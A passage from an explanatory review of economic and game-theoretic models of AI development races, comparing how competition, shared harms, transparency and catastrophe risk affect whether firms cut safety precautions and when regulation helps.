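An accident at one AI company could hurt the others, for instance by frightening customers away from the whole industry. Han and colleagues tested this by letting an UNSAFE firm's setback destroy some or all of a SAFE rival's earnings. In short races, this did not move the dilemma zone's boundaries. A SAFE firm that has lost the prize earns only 0.6 per round, compared with 51 when both firms are SAFE, so losing the 0.6 as well makes little difference.

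In long races, sharing the damage shrinks the reversed dilemma. The risk above which tit-for-tat prevails rises from 25% to 33% if the rival loses half its earnings, and to 50% if it loses everything, at which point no dilemma remains. Han and colleagues infer that shared risk raises developer welfare in long races and reduces the need for intervention. The reasoning is sound within the model, but the improvement is odd in that firms become less careful because care no longer protects them from a careless rival. Complete sharing also gives the same equation as counting the tit-for-tat firm's own risk against it, so the extension may only be removing a dilemma that the original matrix created.

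The extension leaves out the damage that two UNSAFE firms could do to each other. If either firm's setback ruined both, and the setbacks were independent, two UNSAFE firms would keep their gains with probability (1 − p_r)². In a short race, the lower boundary would become 1 − 1/√s. At a speed advantage of 1.5, the dilemma zone would run from about 18% to 71% instead of from 33% to 78%, and the innovation zone would lose almost half its range. Shared ruin seems closer to the accidents that worry people most. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), for example, assumed in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that a disaster permanently ends both competitors' profits.

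### Unequal and networked competitors

In the original model, any firm may race any other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, placed the firms on networks where each one races and copies only its neighbours. On a square grid, the zones hardly moved, whether each firm had four neighbours or eight.

Cimpeanu and colleagues simulated 1,000 firms with an average of four rivals each. When a few firms had far more rivals than the rest, UNSAFE behaviour became much less common in the dilemma zone, although it did not disappear. The reduction was greater when a firm's rivals also tended to race one another.

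A rough calculation suggests why hubs help. In a short race with a 50% setback risk, ignoring ordinary income, a hub with 20 rivals earns 1,000 per round across its races if everyone is SAFE. It could earn 1,500 by going UNSAFE, but its success would lead its rivals to copy it, and its earnings would then fall to 750. A SAFE hub surrounded by imitators keeps its 1,000, which is more than any of its smaller neighbours can earn. For example, a firm with four rivals earns at most 300.

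The result therefore depends on firms copying whoever earns the most in total. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each firm's earnings by its number of rivals, most of the benefit disappeared and the outcomes looked like those on a grid. Real companies might well imitate a market leader because of its size, but they might also notice that its profit on each product is ordinary.

Cimpeanu and colleagues forced some firms to be SAFE permanently, beginning with the best connected, the hubs. In the dilemma zone, at a risk of 50%, converting the hubs sharply reduced UNSAFE behaviour among the remaining firms, and converting less connected firms as well added little. In the innovation zone, at a risk of 10%, doing the same suppressed fast development much more gradually. A regulator unsure which zone it faces could therefore do less damage by constraining a few hubs than by constraining every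 firm. This advantage vanished in long races, where making only the largest hub permanently SAFE, 0.1% of the population, was usually enough to make the whole industry SAFE, even when firms would have earned more by taking risks.

These simulations model an industry of 1,000 firms, which looks more like the broad market for AI products than the contest among a few frontier laboratories. The hubs differ from other firms only in their connections, since every firm has the same two speeds and pays the same for precautions.

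Unequal speed could matter more. Suppose one firm has so much more talent or computing power that it would win even by working SAFE while its rival worked UNSAFE. In a short race, it would then cut corners only if finishing sooner were worth the risk, which is true when the risk is below 1 − 1/s, the lower boundary of the dilemma zone. Above that boundary, the leader chooses to work SAFE and the dilemma zone disappears. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova et al., 2021) reached a compatible result with a different model, in which firms of similar capability faced more pressure to cut their safety spending. However, the leader has to know that its lead is large enough, which is harder to judge when rivals keep their progress secret.

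### When unsafe work delays everyone

The model has a fixed number of rounds, but in practice an accident might slow careful firms as well as careless ones by bringing lawsuits, new approval procedures or a loss of public trust.

In a short race, if the presence of any UNSAFE firm makes the race 20% longer, a speed advantage of 1.5 shrinks to an effective 1.25. The dilemma zone then covers setback risks from 20% to 73%, so it is wider and starts at a lower risk than without the delay. If the delay is 50%, two UNSAFE firms finish no sooner than two SAFE ones would have, so the innovation zone disappears and a safety rule would benefit the firms at any setback risk above zero.

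It is uncertain whether real misconduct causes delays of that size. Trust could also have the opposite effect and raise the reward for speed, if customers buy AI sooner when they believe it is safe. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) still lists how firms, users and regulators influence one another's decisions about safety as an open research question.

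## What happens when outsiders bear the harm or share the benefit?

The original model measures welfare by what developers earn, so it leaves out both the benefit to a patient who gets a new drug a year earlier and the harm to a patient who dies because of a faulty diagnosis.

Han and colleagues mention that a setback could have repercussions for "society as a whole", but the "collective" setbacks in their abstract are the shared ones described earlier, which harm only rival firms. Newer race models can also omit effects on outsiders. Gan points out that a common rule that is best for the laboratories may not be best for society, because the calculation leaves out customers' gains and any losses outside the laboratories.

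### Adding the public to the model

This extension is not in the preprint but uses its payoffs for a short race. It replaces developer welfare with total welfare by adding two quantities. The first, D, is the harm outsiders suffer when an UNSAFE firm has a setback, in multiples of B/W, the prize per round in a SAFE race. The second, v, is what outsiders gain for each unit of prize the firms win.

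In the $120 million race from the first section, B/W is $40 million a year. A D of 1 means harm of $40 million for each year of a two-year fast race, or $80 million per setback. A v of 1 means the public gains a dollar for every dollar of the prize.

Two SAFE firms and the public together gain (1 + v) × B/W per round. If both firms are UNSAFE, the prize arrives s times as fast, but each firm may have a setback, so total welfare is

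[(1 + v) × s × (1 − p_r) − 2 × p_r × D] × B/W

All-SAFE development is better when

p_r > (1 + v)(s − 1) / ((1 + v)s + 2D)

If D and v are both zero, this is the original boundary of 1 − 1/s.

| Outside harm (D) | Outside gain (v) | Lower boundary at s = 1.5 | Lower boundary at s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 33% | 67% |
| 1 | 0 | 14% | 40% |
| 5 | 0 | 4% | 15% |
| 5 | 4 | 14% | 40% |
| 0 | 4 | 33% | 67% |

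*The upper boundary is 78% at s = 1.5 and 89% at s = 3 in every row.*

The upper boundary does not move because it depends only on firms' earnings. Harm to outsiders does not affect those earnings unless something such as liability law makes firms pay for it. So outside harm widens the dilemma zone only by shrinking the innovation zone. At a speed advantage of 1.5, the dilemma zone covers 44 percentage points without outside harm and 73 with a D of 5.

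At a setback risk of 25%, two fast firms expect to earn a combined $45 million a year and two careful firms $40 million, so a safety rule does damage if only the firms' earnings count. But if each setback also does $80 million of harm to the public, the fast race is worth only $25 million a year in total, and the rule is well worth having.

The last row of the table shows that when there is no outside harm, the boundary does not move even if the public gains four times as much as the firms. This is because the public also benefits from a careful race and, by assumption, haste raises the value of the public's benefits and the firms' benefits in the same proportion. A large public benefit therefore makes a given amount of harm less important by comparison, but does not justify more risk by itself.

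The ratio of outside harm to the total social prize, D/(1 + v), determines the boundary. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, similarly concluded that the best form of regulation for new technologies in general depends on how large the potential harm is relative to the benefits.

The ratio also shows how much harm each setback must do to outsiders before a rule is worthwhile. With a speed advantage of 1.5 and a setback risk of 10%, that harm would have to be about 1.2 times the whole social prize. If the risk were 1%, it would have to be about 16 times the prize. Most faults in a shopping assistant would do far less harm than either figure, but an accident that killed large numbers of people could exceed both.

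Two of the extension's assumptions about public benefits are doubtful, and they bias the results in opposite directions. One is that the public loses half its benefit when one of two tied firms has a setback. If the surviving firm could serve everyone, the boundary in the row with D = 5 and v = 4 would rise from 14% to about 20%, which favours speed.

The other assumption is that the public, like the firms, gains one and a half times as much from a technology that arrives in two years instead of three. But if people would use the technology for about 20 years, getting it a year early gives them only about 5% more use. Replacing only this assumption with the 5% figure would lower the boundary in the same row to about 4%. The extended model therefore needs an estimate of how much the public gains when AI arrives sooner. Economists and philosophers have tried to estimate this without using a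 race model.

### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, treated humanity as a single decision-maker. In the simpler of the paper's two models, running an advanced AI for another year raises everyone's consumption by a rate g but has a probability δ of killing everyone. Another year is worthwhile if

g > δ × (value of a year of life ÷ annual consumption per person)

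Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly 6 times annual consumption of about $40,000. If AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% annual risk of extinction, running it for one more year brings a 10% gain and a 6% expected loss. At a 2% annual risk, the expected loss rises to 12%, more than the gain, so it would be best to shut the AI down immediately. Jones invented both risk figures for illustration.

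Even at a risk of 1%, society should eventually stop running the AI, because life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer. How soon depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, which economists call log utility, society should run the AI for 40 years. Consumption would then be 55 times as high, but the total risk of extinction would be about one in three. If well-being instead has an upper limit, as it does when a standard measure of risk aversion equals 2, society should run the AI for only 4.5 years. Consumption would rise by 57%, and the total risk would be 4%.

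Jones's second model calculates how large a one-off risk of extinction would be worth taking to raise growth permanently from 2% to 10% a year. It also covers an extreme case in which consumption immediately becomes infinite.

| Risk aversion | Faster growth | Infinite consumption | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (close to log utility) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
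| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

*Highest one-off extinction risk worth accepting, from Jones.*

If risk aversion is 2 or more, even infinite consumption does not justify a 10% risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports a similar result for extinction risk that builds up as the economy grows. A planner with risk aversion above 1 would tolerate very little risk, however much AI sped up growth, while one at or below 1 would tolerate much more.

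The lower boundary of the dilemma zone concerns setbacks that are usually far less serious than extinction, so these figures cannot be used in its place. Jones also compares using AI with never using it, whereas a firm that takes precautions still finishes its product, so a safety rule only delays the benefit to the public. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be best while the risk can still fall. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, extended Jones's model to allow for such a pause, and in 2025 corrected a coding error that had hidden some cases in which pausing was optimal.

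### Lives saved by arriving sooner

The strongest argument for speed in Jones's paper comes from medicine. If AI halved the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%, average life expectancy would rise from 100 to 200 years, and the acceptable risk from AI, at a risk aversion of 2, would rise from 4.9% to 29%. Extra money matters less as people get richer, but a lower chance of dying from disease directly offsets a higher chance of dying from AI.

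Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this argument much further. Bostrom, a philosopher, considers only people who are alive today and assumes that they have an average of 40 years left. A successful superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it immediately raises life expectancy when

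(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or when x is below about 97%. In terms of the ratio above, success gives each person 34 times as many extra years as failure takes away. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the same calculation would give a cut-off of 33%.

The 97% figure is for a choice between launching now and never launching, so it is of little use for judging precautions that cause a delay. Bostrom also models the choice of when to launch, and under his assumptions people lose much less by waiting than by never launching. People with 40 years left on average have about a 2.5% chance of dying in any given year. If the risk from AI is 20%, a year's delay raises their life expectancy as long as it lowers that risk to 18% or less. If the careful firms in the earlier example were building superintelligence, removing two percentage points of risk would be enough to make their extra year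 of testing worthwhile for people alive today.

Whether a year of work can achieve that depends on how quickly safety improves. Bostrom finds that launching immediately is usually best when the initial risk is low, since there is little risk to remove. Otherwise the best delay is mostly less than ten years. Delays are longest when safety improves at a moderate or fairly slow pace. If safety improves very quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it improves very slowly, waiting achieves little while people continue to die.

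Discounting can move Bostrom's best launch date earlier or later. If people care less about the distant future, centuries of extra life lose much of their value, and the best date moves later. But if life after superintelligence would also be much better than life today, impatient people want it sooner. Treating each added year of life as worth somewhat less than the one before also favours waiting. Bostrom remarks that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once.

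Bostrom suggests that developers be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", moving quickly until they have a system capable of superintelligence, then pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it. Researchers could learn more during that pause than in the preceding years because they would have the actual system to test. The argument is persuasive if one decision-maker controls the launch. In a race, however, a firm that paused at that point could lose the whole prize to a rival that didn't, so each firm would need to know that the others were waiting too. Bostrom also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

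The benefits of speed are also unevenly spread. Bostrom notes that people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable. Not everyone in the first group agrees with him. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström, then 58, worries that AI will prevent him from reaching 65 and calls Bostrom's position abhorrent in present circumstances.

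### Counting future generations

Bostrom's conclusion depends heavily on leaving out people not yet born. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned to analyse the question from the perspective of humanity's long-term survival as well, but dropped this to save space. When a commenter objected that the calculation had "close to zero relevance for policy", Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the paper's perspective as the whole of ethics, but that it might be one part of a more plausible view.

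When future generations count, a much smaller reduction in AI risk can justify delay. Deaths during the delay don't end humanity, so the relevant harm from waiting is the chance that something other than AI causes extinction in the meantime. If that chance were 0.1% a year, to take an illustrative figure, lowering a 20% risk from AI by less than a tenth of a percentage point would be enough to justify a year's delay, compared with two points when only people alive today count. Bostrom made a version of this argument in 2003, showing that even very long delays could be justified if they reduced the risk of extinction.

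Concern for the future can also favour taking more risk. Jones repeated his calculation for infinite consumption with a lower discount rate, again with a risk aversion of 2. The acceptable risk fell from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI did nothing for health. But if AI halved the death rate, the acceptable risk rose from 30% to 91%, because all future generations would also live longer. In a simpler example, doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the number of people alive at any time, so someone who wanted to maximise total well-being would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction in exchange.

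This result holds only if the gamble is the only way to get longer lives. If slower research would produce the same medicine a few decades later, almost all future generations would still get it, and moving faster would help only the people who would otherwise die before then. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. He recognises that many people consider extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risk.

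### Damage that cannot be undone

Jones and Bostrom mostly treat the risk at any given moment as known. In the model in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024), by contrast, nobody knows whether a new technology will turn out to have disastrous uses. Society becomes more confident in the technology with each year that passes without a disaster, but if one occurs, some industries that have adopted the technology will be unable to give it up.

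An industry should adopt the technology when

extra output now > μ × λ × η × (value of what it would lose if it could not switch back)

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, λ is the rate at which a disaster would reveal itself, and η is the chance that the industry is then stuck. In the main example, μ starts at 20%, a disaster would take an average of 20 years to appear, and half the industries would be stuck. The annual harm would be one to five times an industry's output from the technology.

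If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, adopting it in every industry should take about 40 years. By then the probability of disaster has fallen to roughly 3%. If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Under the adoption rule, the first industries should start sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, but the most dangerous ones should wait longer.

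A better technology calls for more delay in Acemoglu and Lensman's model because they assume that the harm grows with the technology's capabilities, so faster progress makes an irreversible mistake more damaging. At their discount rate of 4%, a permanent loss that grows by 3.8% a year is worth 500 times its first year's amount, compared with about 71 times if it grows by 2.6%. The result therefore depends on growth being close to the discount rate. If the harm is smaller than the output from the technology, faster improvement is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

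The delays are long partly because the two technologies are equally productive at first, so society gives up almost nothing by waiting. If the new technology were 30% more productive from the start, the safest industries should adopt it immediately under the same adoption rule. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. They accept that early use might teach people how to use it safely, which would be a reason to experiment in a few industries.

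Firms in the model adopt the technology too quickly because they ignore some of the harm to others. They may also adopt it in the wrong order across industries. For example, disinformation might be profitable for social media companies but disastrous for democracy. Because the harm varies so much between industries, Acemoglu and Lensman find that it can help to ban the technology only in the most dangerous ones until the risk looks low. In the extended race model, each industry would then have its own D and hence its own lower boundary.

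### Risks that grow while people wait

Delay is less attractive if the world is already in danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that speeding up all technologies can lower the total risk of catastrophe even if it raises the risk in the short run. Society spends less time at each dangerous stage, and richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety. The annual risk may therefore rise at first and later fall, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a curve economists use for problems that get worse and then better as countries grow richer.

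Faster progress can reduce the total risk of a catastrophe by shortening the time spent in danger. Suppose that existing technology has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year until somebody invents a remedy 50 years from now. The total risk is then about 39%. If all technology advanced twice as fast, the remedy would arrive in 25 years and the total risk would be about 22%. Doubling the pace lowers the total risk as long as the annual risk less than doubles. If the annual risk tripled instead, the total would rise to about 53%.

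The 2025 version of the paper, whose abstract is in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), goes further and argues that stagnation is not safe if any risky technology already exists. The growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster progress makes people both richer and safer. This is a good objection to treating a halt in all technological progress as the safe option, but it does not imply that every kind of acceleration is good. The papers' abstracts give no estimate of the safest growth rate for AI.

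Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument for faster growth concerns acceleration that affects all sectors equally, so remedies arrive sooner along with dangers. An UNSAFE firm in the race model gains speed by skipping safety work, which brings forward the dangers but not the remedies. The argument therefore offers little support for skipping precautions, although it would support investment that sped up safety research and AI development together.

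Aschenbrenner and Trammell's *Existential risk and growth* (2024) describes exceptions in which acceleration can still increase total risk, either because government policy fails badly enough or because the acceleration itself adds enough danger. An earlier paper by Aschenbrenner, also titled *Existential Risk and Growth*, includes an even bleaker case. If risk grows quickly with the size of the economy and safety research soon runs into diminishing returns, catastrophe may eventually be unavoidable at any speed.

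Competition can cause policy to fail. In a 2019 online discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter objected that fear of falling behind a rival can lead countries to build dangerous technology no matter how rich they are. The same problem arises in the dilemma zone, where greater wealth may make everyone more willing to pay for safety, but a firm that pays for it alone still loses the prize.

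## Do other models of AI racing find the same region?

Economists and political scientists have built several other models of AI races, most of which assume that competitors work out their best move instead of copying whoever does well. In each of these models, competitors can take more risk than they would if they decided together. The models differ on whether a high enough risk makes competitors careful without regulation, as it does in the compliance zone.

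The idea that rivalry weakens precautions predates the dilemma zone. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) described teams that skimp on safety to be the first to build a powerful AI. More teams can increase the danger, as can more enmity, which is how much each team would mind a rival winning.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) generalised this model, and one special case shows how precautions erode. Two states each choose a level of safety between 0 and 1, and the winner's level is the probability that its technology works without a disaster. Each unit of safety a state chooses lowers its performance by one unit, and the state with the higher performance is certain to win. Each state values its own safe victory at 1, its rival's safe victory at 1 − η, where η is enmity, and a disaster at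 0.

Suppose the leader starts with an advantage of Δ and chooses a safety level of s. The laggard can overtake only by lowering its own safety to s − Δ. It would rather lose when

(1 − η) × s > s − Δ

or when s is below Δ/η. The leader therefore goes up to Δ/η and no further. With an enmity of 0.9 and an advantage of 0.45, its safety level is 0.5 and the race has a 50% chance of ending in disaster. If the states start level, neither takes any precautions and disaster is certain.

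Both states would do best if both chose full safety. Speed is useful in this model only for beating the rival, so it has no counterpart to the innovation zone, where moving fast benefits everyone. This kind of model can explain why competitors cut corners, but not when a safety rule would do more harm than good.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, released in September 2026, covers both the benefits and the danger of progress. Several heads of AI companies had recently spoken in favour of pacing, which means limiting the growth of AI capabilities to a speed that safety work can match. Fudenberg and Koh asked when profit-seeking firms would do this without government intervention.

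In their model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, and a firm's capability is the total of its progress so far. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, less than 1. No disaster can happen as long as neither firm's capability exceeds the level that safety knowledge can handle. Once a firm passes that level, a disaster becomes more likely the further the more capable firm is above it, and a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. The less capable firm adds nothing to the danger.

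At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Because α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow when they advance together.

Firms that race go at full speed whatever happens. Firms that pace advance together at speed g, which keeps them exactly on the threshold. If one falls behind, it hurries to catch up while the other holds back. To compare the two approaches, Fudenberg and Koh convert the growing danger of a race into an effective hazard, λ, which is the constant rate of disaster that would leave the value of racing to the firms unchanged.

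Suppose the firms start level and on the threshold. If they pace, their profits grow at a rate of g(α − β) and they face no danger. If they race, their profits grow at α − β, but the effective hazard offsets some of that growth. Pacing is better for both firms when

λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

Slowing down alone costs more. A firm that holds back while its rival races gives up (1 − g)α of its own profit growth, and its rival's progress hurts it as much as ever. A firm with a lead gains by holding back against a rival that never slows down only when

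λ > (1 − g)α

These two cutoffs divide races into three kinds.

| Effective hazard (λ) | Better for both firms | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs | Pacing | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing | Pacing only |

The rows closely match the innovation, dilemma and compliance zones, although the model has no imitation and a different kind of disaster. The middle range has a width of (1 − g)β, so it widens as each firm's progress does more damage to the other's profits. Suppose a firm's progress raises its profits at a rate of 100% a year, its rival's progress lowers them at 95% a year, and safety knowledge advances at half the firms' top speed. The firms would be better off pacing at any effective hazard above 2.5% a year, but racing would remain an equilibrium up to 50% a year. These invented figures are yearly rates of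 disaster, so they are not directly comparable with the 33% and 78% in the 2020 model, which are chances of losing everything over a whole race.

In Fudenberg and Koh's example, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. The effective hazard is 0.9, which lies between them, and the firms discount future profits at a rate of 3. For each unit of a firm's initial profit, racing together is worth 1 / (3 − 1 + 0.9), or 0.3448, and pacing together from a level start is worth 1 / (3 − 0.5), or 0.4.

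Neither firm can get the 0.4 alone. In the example, one firm is on the threshold with a lead of 0.1. If it slows to the pace of safety knowledge, its rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has to race too and ends up with 0.3396, instead of the 0.3448 it would have had by racing from the start. By the same calculation, the leader would get about 0.370 if the rival also slowed to that pace after catching up.

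So the leader loses about 1.5% if the attempt fails and gains about 7% if it succeeds. It would do better to slow down if it saw more than about a one-in-six chance of its rival joining in. With these figures, firms in the middle range may need only a little trust.

Trust is harder to sustain in the 2020 model, since most of its dilemma zone is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a firm gains by breaking an agreement. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the whole middle range is a coordination problem. Each firm sees immediately when the other speeds up and can threaten to race from then on, which removes the gain from cheating. The same threat fails in the short races of the 2020 model because the cheat wins the prize before retaliation can hurt it. Fudenberg and Koh's race has no finish line, so a firm that starts a race must endure the continued racing that follows.

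When two firms are level, one of them cannot make the world safer by slowing down, because its rival's capability then determines the risk. It could therefore be right to race against an opponent that was certain to race. But when risk is high, as in the bottom row of the table, no firm can convince its rival that it is certain to race, because the rival knows that a firm in front would want to hold back.

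Even when risk is high, both firms race on if capabilities are already far beyond the threshold, because waiting for safety knowledge to catch up would sacrifice too much growth and involve too much danger in the meantime. Faster safety research and greater patience make pacing easier to sustain. But when the danger rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety knowledge advances almost as fast as the firms can advance capabilities.

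### How much of the haste comes from the prize?

Gan tried to quantify the difference between racing and a common rule. The race runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three laboratories chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable, and keeps that share fixed throughout the race. The common rule is the single share that maximizes the three laboratories' joint payoff.

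| Situation | Share spent on capability | Length of race | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Racing, with each laboratory counting its own hazard in full | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Racing, without the contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

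*Three laboratories. The figure of 37 months follows from Gan's formula for arrival dates, and the others are Gan's.*

The laboratories have two reasons to go faster than the common rule would allow. One is that each hopes to finish first and win a commercial prize, and a year's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. The other is that a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the stakes of all three, but a laboratory that speeds up counts only the loss of its own stake.

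Gan compares these forces by calculating how much a month's delay must lower cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe, to be worthwhile. Under the common rule, it must lower cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points, which is just enough to make up for receiving the profits a month later. A racing laboratory requires 8.3 points, of which 0.25 make up for the later profits, 0.5 come from ignoring the other laboratories' losses, and 7.5 come from the contest.

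If a delay reduces the danger by between 0.25 and 8.3 points a month, the laboratories would therefore choose it together, but none would choose it alone. This range is another form of the dilemma zone. It depends on how much danger a month of waiting removes, whereas the 2020 model's zone depends on the total danger. A very risky technology could fall below the range if waiting did not make it safer.

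The contest seems to be much the larger cause, but its share depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which accounts for 91% of the difference between racing and the common rule. Removing the effect of shared hazard first lowers the probability to 33%, and the contest then accounts for only 39%. The two causes reinforce each other because a laboratory that ignores two-thirds of the damage it does gives three times as much weight to every private benefit of speed, including a better chance of the prize. The contest's average share over both orders is 65%.

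The inputs are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would spend 50% of their computing power on capability research. The 7.5 points are therefore the value that produces a race that fast in the model, not a measurement of how much real companies care about winning. When Gan lowered the probability of catastrophe at full speed to 25%, the common rule reduced that probability to about 4%, and the contest's average share of the difference fell to 44%. If the probability at full speed is below about 12%, or the race is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest would make the laboratories settle on 50%.

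Because computing power doubles every six months in the model, even a share of 0.06% eventually amounts to a lot of research. Waiting is beneficial because the model also assumes that safety knowledge keeps accumulating in the meantime and that half of the usual progress needs no computing power of its own. Without any accumulation, delay would only prolong the danger, and neither the racing laboratories nor the common rule would slow development. Much as in Bostrom's calculations, the case for delay depends on how fast safety improves.

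### When one laboratory slows down

In Gan's calculations, a single laboratory that slows down without a common rule makes the race safer, but not by much. When one of the three cuts its capability research to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. If one laboratory cuts to 10% instead, the probability falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three do.

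Rivals may not slow down when one laboratory does. In Gan's model, their response to a small cut in its speed depends on how much of their wealth is at stake in the contest. With three laboratories, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each laboratory keeps whether it wins or loses, and speed up if it is worth less than that. In the main example, the prize is worth exactly three times as much, so a small cut by one laboratory would not change the others' speed. A laboratory that had pledged to follow the common rule would also gain by breaking the pledge.

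Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic about commitments. The University of Chicago's public policy school reported that competitors in their model should slow down when one firm convincingly commits to a safer approach, and that all the firms can end up better off (UChicago Harris, 2026). But a commitment might not be believable if the firm would profit by breaking it, as Gan's laboratory would.

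A cautious public project could also encourage private developers to be more careful, according to UChicago Harris. This would not require a company to sacrifice its position in the race, because a government project need not be designed to win.

### What rivals know about each other

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* first assumes that firms see each other's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then add a fixed delay between developing a model and deploying it, because AI companies have internal models that outsiders learn about only later. During this delay, a firm that abandons pacing can work at full speed without its rival noticing. By the time the rival reacts, the firm has a lead equal to (1 − g) times the delay, and it keeps that lead because both then race at the same top speed.

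Between the two cutoffs, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough. With the invented yearly figures used earlier, a discount rate of 10% and a constant danger above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a maximum delay of about seven and a half months at an effective hazard of 5% a year. At 10% a year it is about 19 months, because a more dangerous race makes cheating less attractive. A longer delay puts the firms in the harder kind of dilemma, where both would prefer to pace but neither can rely on the other. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator with access to a firm's internal research could shorten the delay. Above the upper cutoff, firms can sustain pacing however long the delay is.

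Earlier models had given the opposite result. Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the danger could increase when teams knew more about one another's capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues showed that this effect depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small performance advantage raises the chance of winning.

Public information has two effects in their model. Some states discover that they are far apart, so the laggard has little reason to gamble and the leader can be careful without much risk of losing. Others discover that they are almost level, and both cut their precautions. In their main example, the second effect outweighs the first only if decisiveness is above 6. At 6, a state that lowered its safety from 1 to 0.9 against an equal rival would raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 65%. Less decisive races are safer when states know each other's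 capabilities than when each knows only its own. They are at least as safe when states know neither as when each knows only its own, because states are reluctant to cut corners when they don't know whether it will help.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the late 1950s. The Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States hurried to build long-range missiles, and by 1961 it had 40 while the Soviet Union had 4. Openness can also be dangerous when competitors are close, as when the Soviet Union's public launch of Sputnik in 1957 started the space race. The paper's four historical cases fit the theory well, but they are a weak test of it because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations.

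The models disagree about transparency less than they appear to, because knowing a competitor's capabilities is more useful to firms that have an agreement to enforce. In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, each competitor chooses its level of safety once, so it can use information to judge how close the race is but not to enforce an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can change speed at any time, so they can also use information to check whether their rival is still keeping to the slower pace.

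Gan considers a more drastic form of openness, in which every laboratory immediately publishes everything it learns about making AI more capable. No laboratory can then get ahead, so the race disappears. Each laboratory's research also advances all the others and, in the same proportion, adds to the hazard they all face. The laboratories therefore slow to the same pace as under the common rule, without anyone imposing that rule.

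This is a surprising argument for open publication, which people more often criticise for speeding AI up. It holds only if laboratories publish all their research promptly, because one that publishes late gets a head start and one that keeps some research private has a reason to race again. Gan's model also leaves out the possibility that foreign competitors could read the findings without publishing their own.

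### Does high risk make firms careful?

In the 2020 model, high risk makes firms careful because a setback ruins the firm that cut corners. High risk may do less to encourage care when a disaster would hit every firm, because a firm's own care may not protect it from a disaster caused by a rival.

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race to achieve artificial general intelligence even though its expected value is negative. With fewer firms, it is still worth achieving on average. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the three researchers, told UChicago Harris that a catastrophe would affect a firm "whether they're in the market or not", so it might as well try to win.

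The critical number of firms also matters for policy on computing power and other resources. Giving each firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence closer. When there are few firms, it can also make the outcome safer, because they spend some of the extra on precautions. Above the critical number, it makes the outcome less safe. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce safety in an industry of two or three firms but improve it in a crowded one.

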